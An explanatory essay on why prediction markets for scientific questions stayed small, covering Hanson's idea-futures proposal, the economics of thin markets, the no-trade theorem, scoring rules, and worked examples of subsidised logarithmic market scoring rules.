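# Why prediction markets on scientific questions stayed small, and what that means for forecasting AI

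## What it means to bet on a scientific question

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so observers can read the price as the event's probability. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, proposed opening such markets on disputed scientific questions. He argued that a price on whether a theory is right would give journalists and governments an honest measure of expert opinion, because anyone who thought the price wrong could profit by correcting it.

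Traders have put far more money into elections and sport than into science. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $8.5 billion of trading on the 2024 US elections and $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms at the two leading exchanges. Sport is bigger still, and it drove most of the growth that brought the two exchanges' combined trading to $53 billion in July 2026, according to Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*. In the spring of 2024, one of Kalshi's more popular markets was on whether anyone would validate a room-temperature superconductor that year. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren’t popular* (2024) put its trading in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A frightening question can attract more. By June 2026 traders had exchanged about $14 million on whether the World Health Organization would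 declare a hantavirus pandemic that year, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. But such cases are rare, and Hanson told CoinDesk (2020) that the overall performance of prediction markets had disappointed him.

Evidence on why prediction markets on scientific questions stayed small, and on how informative prices in a small market are, comes from economic theory, experiments that compare markets with polls and tournaments, and markets on whether published studies replicate. It also comes from the histories of individual platforms, the trading records of the large exchanges, and forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known.

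### A contract and its price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a second laboratory confirms a reported superconductor by the end of next year, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the buyer gains 70 cents if the confirmation comes and loses 30 cents if it doesn't. The person on the other side puts up the remaining 70 cents, loses it if the confirmation comes, and gains 30 cents if it doesn't. Before fees, the two sides' gains and losses add up to zero.

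If a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 when a claim proves true, someone who thinks the chance is 40% has a reason to buy, because they expect to collect 40 cents on average. Someone who puts the chance at 20% has a reason to sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance, at a price somewhere in the middle of the traders' opinions.

Where in the middle is less obvious. The economist Charles Manski complained in 2004 that nobody had given a logical basis for treating the price as a probability, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with a model. They assumed traders with logarithmic utility, for whom halving their wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q*, and who faces a price π, then wants to hold

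*x* = *y* (*q* − π) / (π (1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases must equal sales, and that happens exactly when π is the average belief, with each belief weighted by its holder's wealth. Three traders with $100 each who believe 10%, 30% and 50% produce a price of 30 cents: the optimist buys about 95 contracts from the pessimist and the trader in the middle stays out. Give the optimist $300 and the price rises to 38 cents, although nobody has learned anything about superconductors.

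In Manski's own example, traders do not mind risk, so they bet everything they have. At 30 cents, $100 buys 333 contracts, while $100 on the other side, at 70 cents, covers only 143. The market therefore balances when 70% of the traders think the chance is below 30%, and their average belief could be some way from the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as an extreme case. With ordinary caution and moderately scattered beliefs, they found that the average belief was typically within one percentage point of the price. The gap was widest for prices near zero or $1, which is a reason to trust a 2-cent price less than a 40-cent one.

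Trading records offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, which is consistent with traders overpaying for unlikely outcomes. But the confidence interval for that loss includes zero, and when the analysis weighted each event equally instead of each dollar, these purchases made a profit of 4.1 cents per dollar.

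A contract pays in dollars, so its price also depends on what a dollar will be worth if the event happens, and more trading doesn't change this. Hanson noted that few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it.

### Order books, thin markets and resolution

On most exchanges, a price exists only because somebody has offered to trade at it. The order book lists those offers. The highest offer to buy the superconductor contract might be 28 cents and the lowest offer to sell 32 cents, and a trade happens only when someone accepts another person's offer. If nobody trades, the screen keeps showing the last price, even if it reflects old news.

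Liquidity is how much a person can trade without moving the price much. Trading volume is the total money that has changed hands. A contract can build up volume over a year and still have almost no open orders on the day someone checks its price. Volume figures also depend on how trades are counted. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* counts every contract at its $1 face value, so 1,000 contracts bought at 30 cents each add $1,000 to the total, although the buyer paid $300.

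A thin market has so few traders or so little money that small trades move the price and errors go uncorrected. Works in Progress uses arithmetic to explain why the errors persist. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents, a well-informed trader knows that 60 cents is right, and buying $100 worth is enough to raise the price to 60. The trader pays about 55 cents per contract on average, gets about 180 contracts, and can expect a profit of around $9, an amount for which few people will read a physics paper.

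Some markets use play money, points with no cash value that people trade to gain standing or sometimes prizes. In 1990 Hanson was planning one, a game played by email for "bragging rights". It would avoid the gambling laws and spare academics the embarrassment of dealing in cash, but he conceded that the incentives become "suspect" without money.

Every contract also needs a resolution, which is a ruling on what happened, based on criteria written in advance. Those criteria determine what the price measures. The Polymarket contract on hantavirus, priced at 5%, was about whether the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare a *pandemic*. A similar-looking Kalshi contract, priced at 7%, was about whether the WHO would declare a public-health emergency of international concern. Neither price is the probability that many people fall ill. Disputes over rulings are uncommon. Jia, Zhou and colleagues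 (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, found 4,334 disputes against more than 2.1 million proposed rulings on Polymarket, or about one in 490. But most markets there concern matches or cryptocurrency prices, where the outcome is usually plain to everyone, unlike the question of whether a scientific theory has won.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcome is known, anyone can grade a market price the same way as a person's forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

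The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters expect their best score when they state their true probability. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes 30% and states 30% expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 10% instead raises the expected score to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. In general, if the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) plus the square of the difference between *q* and the stated probability, so it is lowest when the two are equal. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, builds on this result. Without the squaring, the forecaster who believes 30% would expect 0.42 for stating 30% and a better score, 0.30, for stating 0%.

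Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 30% chance, about six should happen; if ten do, the forecasts were too low. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Imagine 100 experiments of which 30 succeed. One forecaster says 30% every time. Another says 60% for 40 of them, of which 24 succeed, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 succeed. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.15 rather than 0.21) because they could tell promising experiments from poor ones. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses the standard method of splitting the Brier score into calibration, which is zero for both forecasters here, and refinement, which accounts for the whole difference.

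Brier scores are comparable only between forecasts on the same questions. Jia and colleagues found that Polymarket's prices before professional basketball games closely matched how often teams won. Because basketball games are hard to predict, the prices still scored 0.2034, not far below the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. A score near zero may mean only that the questions were easy.

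### Hanson's proposal

The idea of treating research as betting predates 1990. *Idea Futures Publications*, Hanson's bibliography, lists W. Hofstee's 1984 "betting reconstruction" of empirical research. Hanson added a detailed design for an institution, with banks and judges, and answered some thirty objections. He presented the proposal at a conference on gambling in London, and the journal *Social Epistemology* published it in 1995 with comments from three professors.

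Hanson complained that universities reward popularity. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, and a researcher who proves right after failing to get tenure gains little by pointing it out. Hanson wanted people to gain credit for being right, with more for being right against the majority, and to lose credit for being wrong. Bets already work this way. If a contract pays $1, a winning buyer makes 70 cents if it cost 30 cents but only 10 cents if it cost 90. Hanson called his scheme "idea futures", by analogy with corn futures.

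One of Hanson's scenarios rewrites the history of continental drift. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915, contemporaries thought it impossible, and he died an outsider in 1930, some three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. In Hanson's version, Wegener opens a market that a panel of geologists will judge in a century, and he offers a token bet at 1–4 odds, thereby claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents must accept that estimate or spend money to push it down. As evidence accumulates, the price rises, and Wegener or his children sell at a profit without waiting for the verdict. The scenario depends heavily on this early sale, which needs a buyer, because it is how anyone could profit within a lifetime from a question that takes a century to settle. Hanson acknowledged that on very long questions the extra return for being right might be too small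 to justify the wait.

In March 1989 two chemists, Pons and Fleischmann, announced cold fusion, or "fusion in a jar", at a press conference, and months of claims and failed confirmations followed. Hanson suggested that with a betting market on cold fusion, newspapers could have printed the current price on the science page, and a staged announcement that didn't move the price might not have been news. A company trying to build on cold fusion could also have bet against it as insurance. It would then have risked money only on its own ability to develop the technology if the effect was real.

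The third story involves no controversy. A fictional Great Science Foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, so it spends millions subsidising betting markets on the answer rather than choosing a research team. The price soon implies a 5% chance that the mass exceeds 0.1 electronvolts. Gung Ho Labs estimates that two researchers could answer the question in three years for about $300,000. They do the experiment and find that the chance is at most 0.1%, while the market price is 4%. The lab keeps the result secret and bets against a high mass until the price reaches 2.5%. It then publishes, argues its case for a few months, and begins to sell its bets when the price has fallen to 0.7%, taking in $400,000.

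Hanson does not give the size of this market, but we can estimate it from his prices. Contracts that pay $1 if the mass is low would have cost the laboratory about 96.75 cents on average and sold for at most 99.3 cents, a gain of about 2.5 cents each. To make $400,000, the laboratory would have needed roughly 16 million contracts, which would have cost about $15 million. Hanson's design lets traders keep their stakes in shares, so the money could stay invested, but the laboratory would still have to find it. The neutrino market would also have to be very liquid to absorb these purchases while its price moved by only 1.5 cents.

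Hanson knew that ordinary bettors had little interest in scientific questions. English bookmakers, who could legally take bets on science, told him there was little demand. They accepted a few on subjects like UFOs and the Yeti, mainly to get into the newspapers and attract customers for sports betting. Hanson hoped that scientists with strong opinions would be keener, and thought that even $100 staked on a question would create a visible consensus and some incentive for honesty. A market that small could show a consensus, but the incentive is doubtful because traders would earn so little by correcting the price.

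But the 1990 paper already included a subsidy. It proposed that philanthropists fund an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to buy and sell, and that loses money only to people who move the price towards the final verdict. *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson, 1995) made this subsidy central to the case. Hanson called the sponsor's money an "information prize" and wrote that a researcher with new results could expect to profit from the program "even if no one else ever traded". Such markets had to buy knowledge more cheaply than grants and ordinary prizes do, after counting the extra work of wording questions, judging them and following prices, but they did not have to rival the Chicago Board of Trade. Hanson admitted that nobody yet knew whether they would be cheaper.

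## Theory: why traders stay away from scientific questions

Hanson's subsidy would be unnecessary if enough people wanted to bet on science without it. Whitaker and Mazlish, writing in Works in Progress, argued that hardly anyone does. They sorted the people who trade in any market into savers, who want their wealth to grow, gamblers, who want excitement, and "sharps", professionals who profit by knowing more than the people they trade with. A market on a scientific question offers little to any of these groups. Whitaker and Mazlish rejected the usual explanation, that gambling laws keep prediction markets small, because Britain permits these markets and still has few outside sport.

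### Savers, gamblers and professionals

Savers stay away because a prediction contract creates no wealth. A company uses its shareholders' money to produce things, so someone who holds a broad mix of shares can expect to gain over the years without any special insight. The two sides of a contract on a superconductor only pass money between them, and the exchange takes a fee. The average trader therefore loses a little, but would have earned interest by leaving the money in a bank.

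Gamblers will accept an average loss if they enjoy the bet, but they like bets that end soon, on events they already follow. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found only £5,190 staked on who would win Wimbledon that summer. A match then under way at a minor tournament in Naples, where nobody ranked above 87th in the world was playing, had attracted £227,421, about 44 times as much. Both bets were on tennis, so the gap suggests that the wait itself matters, although this is a single pair of markets and people would have kept betting on Wimbledon until July. Elections show a similar pattern. Excluding trades after polling day, 42% of the trading on the 2020 US presidential race came in the final week. Most scientific questions take a long time to resolve and have no fans. Whitaker and Mazlish mention one exception, the rush to reproduce the supposed room-temperature superconductor LK-99,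 when laboratories streamed their tests live and people followed along on Twitter.

Professional traders prefer markets where other people have put in a lot of money. A trader who can beat the price by 1% in a billion-dollar market has more to gain ($10 million) than one who can beat it by 10% in a $50 million market ($5 million), and the gains have to cover salaries. Without savers or gamblers, professionals can only trade with one another, which Whitaker and Mazlish compare to joining a poker table where all the other players are champions.

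Some markets, such as those for currency and insurance, thrive with professionals on both sides because one side is hedging, which means it accepts a loss on average in exchange for a payment when it most needs the money. Hanson, who expected companies to hedge in science markets too, pointed out that corn futures flourish although few people have opinions about the price of corn. But farmers and grain buyers lose money directly when that price moves. Whitaker and Mazlish argue that firms want protection against financial losses, whatever event causes them. A copper producer that fears superconductors can already bet against the price of copper, and that bet also pays if a recession lowers the price. Since the early 1980s, banks have invented contracts on interest rates, inflation and dividends, but very few on non-financial events. Whitaker and Mazlish conclude that few clients wanted contracts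 on such events. That is a reasonable inference, but banks may also have avoided these contracts because they are hard to word.

### The no-trade theorem

When professionals can trade only with each other, each has to worry that the other side wants to trade because it knows something they don't. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that under certain conditions this worry stops trade altogether, even when everyone has just received private news.

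Their theorem assumes that traders do not enjoy risk and have already made every trade that could benefit all sides, including any bets that their different opinions justified. It also assumes that they agree on how to read evidence. They may disagree about whether the superconductor is real, but they agree on how likely each laboratory result would be if it were real and if it were not. Finally, it assumes that when a trade takes place, everyone's willingness to accept it is common knowledge, meaning that each trader knows the others are willing, knows that the others know this, and so on.

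The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after the private news arrives, everyone accepts some trade and at least one person gains from it. Before the news, the traders could have agreed to make that trade whenever such circumstances arose. Everyone would have expected to do at least as well under that agreement, and at least one person would have expected to do better. But the theorem assumes that the traders had already made all such agreements. The only trades still possible are therefore ones that leave everyone indifferent, and traders who dislike risk will reject even those.

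Milgrom and Stokey's numerical example shows how traders reason. The version here replaces their abstract states of the world with five laboratory results relevant to the superconductor.

| Laboratory result | Chance of this result | Chance that the superconductor is real, given this result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ana cannot distinguish result 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Ben cannot distinguish 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. They consider an even $1 bet, which Ana wins if the superconductor is real. The actual result is 3. Ana knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she puts her chance of winning at two-thirds and wants to bet. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he puts his own chance of winning at two-thirds and also wants to bet.

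Each then considers what the other's acceptance would reveal. If the result were 1, Ben would know it and refuse. So if Ana knew that the result was 1 or 2, Ben's acceptance would mean that it was 2, which favours Ben, and she should refuse. Similarly, Ana would refuse if the result were 5. So if Ben knew that the result was 4 or 5, Ana's acceptance would mean that it was 4, which favours Ana, and he should refuse. In the actual case, Ana knows that the result is 3 or 4. Because Ben would refuse after 4, his acceptance would mean that it is 3, where the chances are even. Ben can work out the same thing about Ana. Each had felt two-thirds sure of winning, but a bet that both accept would give them only an even chance, so the slightest dislike of risk is enough to make them decline.

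Few people reason this far. Whitaker and Mazlish call the theorem an unrealistic limit that a market approaches as savers and gamblers leave. Hanson described a simpler version of the problem, writing that it is wise to decline a stranger's offer to bet on an oddball subject because the offer itself is information. He thought the danger was smaller for well-known controversies, where many traders have already studied the claim. He was also counting on scientists with strong opinions, and a scientist who is sure that the other side is wrong will bet regardless of the theorem.

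### Who pays for the information

Even if people do trade, once the price reflects everything anyone knows, nobody has a reason to find out more, because research costs money and the price is free to see. Grossman and Stiglitz modelled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, each trader can pay a cost *c* to learn part of what determines an asset's return, and those who don't pay see only the price. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for information they could get for free. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing and the first person to buy information would profit, so neither situation can last.

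Noise resolves the contradiction. In the model, the supply of the asset varies at random, so someone who sees the price rise cannot tell whether informed traders are buying or supply has fallen. The informed keep an advantage, and more people buy information until the advantage only just covers its cost. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve fully, the share of the learnable information that the price fails to convey is

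(e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where *a* measures the traders' dislike of risk and *n* is the variation that research can explain divided by the variation that nobody can predict. If research can explain half of the total, *n* is 1. The price then misses 22% of the learnable information when *ac* is 0.1, and 82% when *ac* is 0.3. Above about 0.35, nobody pays for research and the price conveys none of it. These figures are only illustrative, because the model's asset can take any value, unlike a contract that pays $1 or nothing.

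The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because more noise draws in enough informed traders to offset it exactly. This qualifies Whitaker and Mazlish's argument. A market needs some people who trade for reasons other than having better information, but in this model the quality of the price depends on the cost of becoming better informed, which for a scientific question may include the cost of running an experiment. Grossman and Stiglitz also expected markets to be thin when almost nobody or almost everybody is informed. Many scientific questions probably move from the first condition to the second, since few people know anything beyond the published literature before an experiment and anyone can read the result once it is out.

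### The cost of tied-up money

A trader who knows more than the market still has to wait for the question to resolve. Suppose the exchange requires each side to deposit its full possible loss and pays no interest on deposits, while traders could earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere would then grow to *G* = (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars over *T* years. Suppose also that a trader is risk-neutral, plans to hold until the question resolves, and knows that the event's true probability is *q*.

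- Buying at price *p* ties up *p* dollars, which would otherwise have grown to *pG*. The contract pays $1 with probability *q*, so buying is worthwhile only if *q* is above *pG*.
- Selling ties up 1 − *p* dollars, which would have grown to (1 − *p*)*G*. The seller collects $1 with probability 1 − *q*, so selling is worthwhile only if *q* is below 1 − (1 − *p*)*G*.

If the true chance lies between 1 − (1 − *p*)*G* and *pG*, neither trade pays, and the price can stay where it is. This range is always *G* − 1 wide, although part of it may fall below 0% or above 100%.

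At 4% a year for ten years, *G* is 1.48. If a contract on an event that cannot happen trades at 32 cents, someone who bets against it deposits 68 cents and is certain to collect $1 in ten years. Invested at 4% instead, the same 68 cents would grow to slightly more than $1. So even a trader who is certain of the outcome has no reason to correct a price that is wrong by 32 percentage points.

| Years to resolution | *G* at 4% a year | Highest price that can persist on an impossible event | True chances at which nobody can profit from a 50-cent price |
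|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 4 cents | 48% to 52% |
| 5 | 1.22 | 18 cents | 39% to 61% |
| 10 | 1.48 | 32 cents | 26% to 74% |
| 20 | 2.19 | 54 cents | any |

Hanson imagined a market on continental drift that would last a century. On these terms, *G* would be about 50, and any price from 2 to 98 cents could persist whether or not the theory was true.

Traders can often sell early, which weakens the result. Hanson observed that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without counting on living to ninety. If a trader pays 68 cents to bet against the impossible event when its price is 32 cents, and that price falls to 20 cents within a year, the bet is worth 80 cents, a gain of 18%. But with nine years left, a buyer who planned to hold to the end would pay only about 70 cents, so the early profit depends on finding a buyer who also expects to resell or who ignores the cost of waiting. Hanson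 conceded that someone could also push the price of a long-running question the wrong way and hold it there, hoping that better-informed traders would run out of patience and quit at a loss.

Paying interest on stakes reduces the cost. Hanson's plan to keep stakes invested in shares would remove most of it, and the large exchanges have adopted a partial version. On 10 October 2024, five months after Whitaker and Mazlish's essay appeared, Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on open positions as well as cash. Kalshi's help page now gives a rate of 3.5%, which the exchange can change at any time, for US customers with an average balance of at least $250. That is slightly more than the 3.35% a year that the brokerage Robinhood offered its premium customers on idle cash in February 2026 (*High-Yield Cash Program interest rate (APY)*). Someone who would otherwise keep their money in such an account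 gives up almost nothing by trading.

Kalshi pays interest on a position's market value, which reduces what a trader gives up by holding it. Suppose the rate stays at 3.5% and the price does not move for ten years. If the trader could earn 4% elsewhere, the highest price that can persist on an impossible event is between 6 and 7 cents, compared with 32 cents without interest. A trader who would otherwise own a share fund with an expected return of 7% gives up more, so the limit is 36 cents, compared with 49 cents without interest.

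Polymarket was more selective, offering 4% a year in March 2026 on positions in 13 listed events to keep long-term prices accurate. All 13 concerned elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine, so positions on scientific questions earned no interest. Even if every contract paid interest, Whitaker and Mazlish would not expect savers to start trading, because savers can get the same interest without betting.

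### Public prices, slow verdicts and scientific careers

The people who would gain most from an accurate price on a scientific question, such as a magnet manufacturer, a journalist or a ministry, can look it up without trading. An exchange could show prices only to subscribers, but subscribers could pass them on. The traders who supply the information therefore have no way to charge everyone who benefits from it, which economists call a free-rider problem. A sponsor could pay on everyone's behalf, but Whitaker and Mazlish doubted that many would, partly because small gains in accuracy rarely change a decision. They noted that most people act the same way on a 63% chance as on a 60% chance.

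Traders also have to trust that somebody will rule on the question, and rule correctly. Suppose a trader is certain that a claimed superconductor is real, but sees a 15% chance that vague criteria will lead the judges to rule against it. A contract that pays $1 is then worth at most 85 cents to that trader, so its price depends on how the criteria are worded as well as on whether the superconductor is real. An uncertain resolution date makes the contract even harder to value, because nobody knows what *T* to put in the formula.

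Careful judging costs money that a small market doesn't have. Hanson proposed to solve this with a lottery. Suppose traders have $10 at stake, and the judge charges $5 but may take at most 10% of the pool. The whole $10 goes into a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying $50. If the lottery pays out, 10% of the new pool covers the judge's fee. If it doesn't, every contract becomes worthless and no ruling is needed. The method is fair on average, but people who wanted to bet on physics must also gamble on a lottery. Hanson suggested that traders could insure against the lottery's outcome, and accepted that risk aversion would limit how far a market could take the idea.

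Scientists are often best placed to correct a price, but they earn little by doing so in a thin market, and a tenure committee will not count the trade. Hanson saw that his scheme needed new attitudes as well as new markets. He wanted universities to weigh trading records alongside publications, and colleagues to ask people who voice strong opinions whether they had bet money on those opinions. Getting universities to use trading records is hard because they have no reason to consult them until many scientists have them, and scientists have little reason to build them up until universities consult them.

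One of Hanson's own examples shows that a winning betting record may do little to persuade scientists to consider a theory. Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist, could not interest academic meteorologists in his unorthodox theory of long-term weather cycles. From June 1988 he bet on the weather with the bookmaker William Hill, which based its odds on the national weather service's forecasts. Over six months in 1990, by Hanson's account, Corbyn won 80% of about 25 bets a month. The bookmaker changed its odds, but the weather service still ignored the theory. A run of winning bets does not prove a theory. Weather bets also settle quickly enough for someone to build a record in months, while a researcher who bets on the nature of dark matter may have to wait a whole career for the first result.

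### Objections from the philosophy of science

A market on a theory can pay out only if somebody eventually decides whether the theory is right, and philosophers disagree about what such a decision establishes. Hanson used the definition of the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that truth is the opinion on which all investigators are fated to agree. Hanson left aside whether that final opinion describes the world as it is, and argued that no better standard was available for rewarding scientists. He admitted that opinions may converge less often than people like to think, since some old controversies used concepts that no longer make sense, and he asked historians to check by sampling questions from past centuries. He suggested adding a verdict of "too vague to judge" for questions that never become clear.

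Arthur Diamond, one of the three professors who commented on the proposal in *Social Epistemology*, thought the markets would work best on claims that depend little on theory, because an advance in theory can leave an old hypothesis meaningless. The historian Thomas Kuhn had similarly argued that scientific revolutions change what terms mean. Hanson agreed that stable meanings would help, but replied that changes of meaning may cause trouble for every way of funding research. That answers only part of the objection, because a research group can change direction when its question stops making sense, while a contract's wording is fixed until it pays out. Diamond also warned that constructivists, sociologists who study how social processes settle what counts as a scientific fact, would find Hanson naive. Hanson shared their suspicion of scientists' accounts of themselves, and replied that he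 wanted to speed up the process, which they had given no reason to oppose.

Another objection is that a published price could narrow scientific debate, because people might defer to a number with little thought behind it. Hanson replied that people would see that such a market had little trading, and that anyone who spotted an error in the price could profit by correcting it. The profit argument is much weaker for a question that takes ten years to resolve, because tying up money for that long is costly. Hanson wanted people to bet on what they assert, but not on wild ideas they only suggest. Someone who thought a theory was false but might inspire something useful could bet that it would, although Hanson admitted that judges would find such bets harder to settle.

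Markets might also encourage secrecy. Diamond expected a shrewd scientist to bet slowly and quietly so that others could not guess the result from the trades. Hanson answered with a sponsored market maker that treats one large trade no worse than a series of small ones, which removes the reason to trade slowly. But he had acknowledged in 1990 that a researcher with a finding of unclear significance might still keep it private and wait. He added that academics already do this with ideas too small to publish.

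Diamond also asked whether the well-paid elite that Hanson criticised would dominate the betting. Hanson said that he objected only to influence unrelated to good work, not to unequal influence itself, and doubted that the same people would come out on top. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model implies that richer traders' beliefs have more weight in the price. People who bet badly lose their money in the long run, but on questions that take decades to settle, a rich trader who is wrong can keep that influence for a long time.

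### What theory leaves open

People do trade on private information, although the no-trade theorem, taken literally, rules this out. How much they trade depends on how many of them are overconfident, careless or trading for fun, which can't be derived from a theorem. Similarly, the calculation about tied-up money gives the range in which a wrong price can persist, but not where in that range the price will settle. Some scientists may also correct a price at a small loss because the error annoys them.

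A lack of trading doesn't prove that a price is uninformative. Milgrom and Stokey also showed that, under their assumptions, prices can adjust to reflect everyone's private news without any trades. They left it to other models to explain how. In Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), the economist David Glasner objects that the difficulty is hidden in their assumption that every trader can calculate the right price in advance. In a real order book, somebody has to post an offer before the price can move. Experiments would have to test whether a dozen well-informed people with small stakes will do that often enough to produce a good price, and whether just asking them would work as well.

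## Theory: how a sponsor can pay for a price

Most traders have no reason to trade on a scientific question when they can only win money from one another. A sponsor can give them a reason by agreeing to lose money. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), Hanson showed how to do this at a cost the sponsor knows in advance. He called the method a market scoring rule because people take turns using a single scoring rule.

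### Taking turns with a scoring rule

The sponsor begins by publishing a probability, say 50% that a second laboratory will confirm the superconductor. Anyone can replace that number with their own at any time. Once the outcome is known, each person receives the score of the number they entered minus the score of the number they replaced. In symbols, if the outcome is *i*, a person who changed the forecast from *r*₀ to *r*₁ receives

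*s*ᵢ(*r*₁) − *s*ᵢ(*r*₀)

where *s* is a proper scoring rule, this time one in which higher scores are better. If the difference is negative, the person pays it, so everyone has to deposit their largest possible loss when they make a change.

Traders can't change the number they are replacing, so each does best by maximising the first term. Under a proper rule, that means stating their true probability. Anyone who disagrees with the current number expects to gain by changing it. The sponsor has put in money that the traders as a group can expect to win, so the no-trade theorem does not rule out trading.

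Suppose a forecast's score is $100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A physicist raises the forecast from 50% to 80%, and an engineer then lowers it to 70%.

| | If the second laboratory confirms | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist, 50% to 80% | +$47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Engineer, 80% to 70% | −$13.35 | +$40.55 |
| Both together | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |

Together they receive exactly what one person would have received for moving the forecast straight from 50% to 70%, because the scores in between cancel out. The sponsor's payment therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, as Hanson showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A thousand traders cost the sponsor no more than one trader who ends at the same forecast, and if the last forecast is worse than the first, the sponsor makes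 a profit.

An order book fails when only one person knows anything about a question, because nobody is there to take the other side of the trade. *Issues In Information Market Design* explains why other people don't leave offers standing. If news makes an old offer too generous, somebody will accept it and the person who made it will lose money, but if news makes it less generous, nobody will accept it.

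A simple scoring rule works for a single forecaster, but when many people answer the same question, the sponsor also needs a way to combine their answers. Hanson called this the opinion pool problem. A sponsor might want events that every forecaster considers unrelated to stay unrelated in the combined forecast, and might also want new evidence to have the same effect whether it arrives before or after the forecasts are combined. Any formula that meets both conditions just copies one of the forecasters.

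A market scoring rule is an ordinary scoring rule when one person uses it, but works like a market when many do, since each person sees the current number and has to decide whether they know better. Hanson therefore expected it to match markets when many people forecast each question and to match scoring rules when only one does, although he based this on theory rather than data. One trader is enough to produce a price, but that price contains only that trader's knowledge.

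### The logarithmic formula

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) uses the logarithmic score from the table. It can also run as a market maker that sells contracts paying $1, which gives traders exactly the same gains and losses. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of contracts sold so far on outcome *i*, and define the cost function

*C* = *b* · ln(Σ e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

where the sum runs over all *n* possible outcomes. A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase increases *C*. The current price of outcome *i* is

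*p*ᵢ = e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σ e^(*q*ⱼ/*b*)

so prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. If all outcomes start at the same price, the sponsor cannot lose more than *b* · ln *n*, however many people trade.

With two outcomes and *b* = $100, the sponsor can lose at most 100 · ln 2, or $69.31. To raise the price of "yes" from 50 to 80 cents, the physicist has to make e^(*q*/100) four times as large for "yes" as for "no", which takes 100 · ln 4 (about 138.6) contracts. The purchase raises *C* from $69.31 to $160.94, so the physicist pays $91.63, an average of 66 cents per contract. If the laboratory confirms the result, the contracts pay $138.63, for a profit of $47.00. If it doesn't, the physicist loses the $91.63.

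If 80% is the true chance, the physicist's expected gain is 0.8 × $47.00 − 0.2 × $91.63, or about $19.27. In general, a trader who moves the price from *p* to the true probability *r* expects to gain *b* times the relative entropy,

*r* · ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) · ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))

which measures how far one probability is from another and equals zero when they are the same. Here it is 0.1927.

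Few people would study a physics question for $19. To offer an expected $2,000 for the same correction, the sponsor needs a *b* of about $10,400, which raises the sponsor's maximum loss to about $7,200. With that subsidy, a trader could expect to earn about $209 by correcting a price from 50 to 60 cents, compared with the $9 or so that Whitaker and Mazlish calculated for a thin market.

The trader, however, has to deposit about $9,500 to earn the expected $2,000. If deposits earn no interest and the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the interest lost over about five years cancels the expected gain. The trader's attitude to risk also affects the price. A trader who doesn't mind risk and thinks only about the current trade will move the price all the way to their own belief. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) relies on this property in its trading experiments. Cautious traders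 stop earlier. For example, a trader with logarithmic utility and $20,000 in total wealth who believes the probability is 80% would move this price only to about 71%.

### How much subsidy to offer

If *b* is too small, anyone can move the price a lot with a little money, and if it is too large, even well-informed traders barely move it. The table shows both effects for a question with two outcomes that starts at 50%.

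| *b* | Sponsor's maximum loss | Price after someone spends $50 on "yes" | Expected gain from correcting 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.93 | 99.7% | $1.93 |
| $100 | $69.31 | 69.7% | $19.27 |
| $1,000 | $693 | 52.4% | $193 |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | 50.2% | $1,927 |

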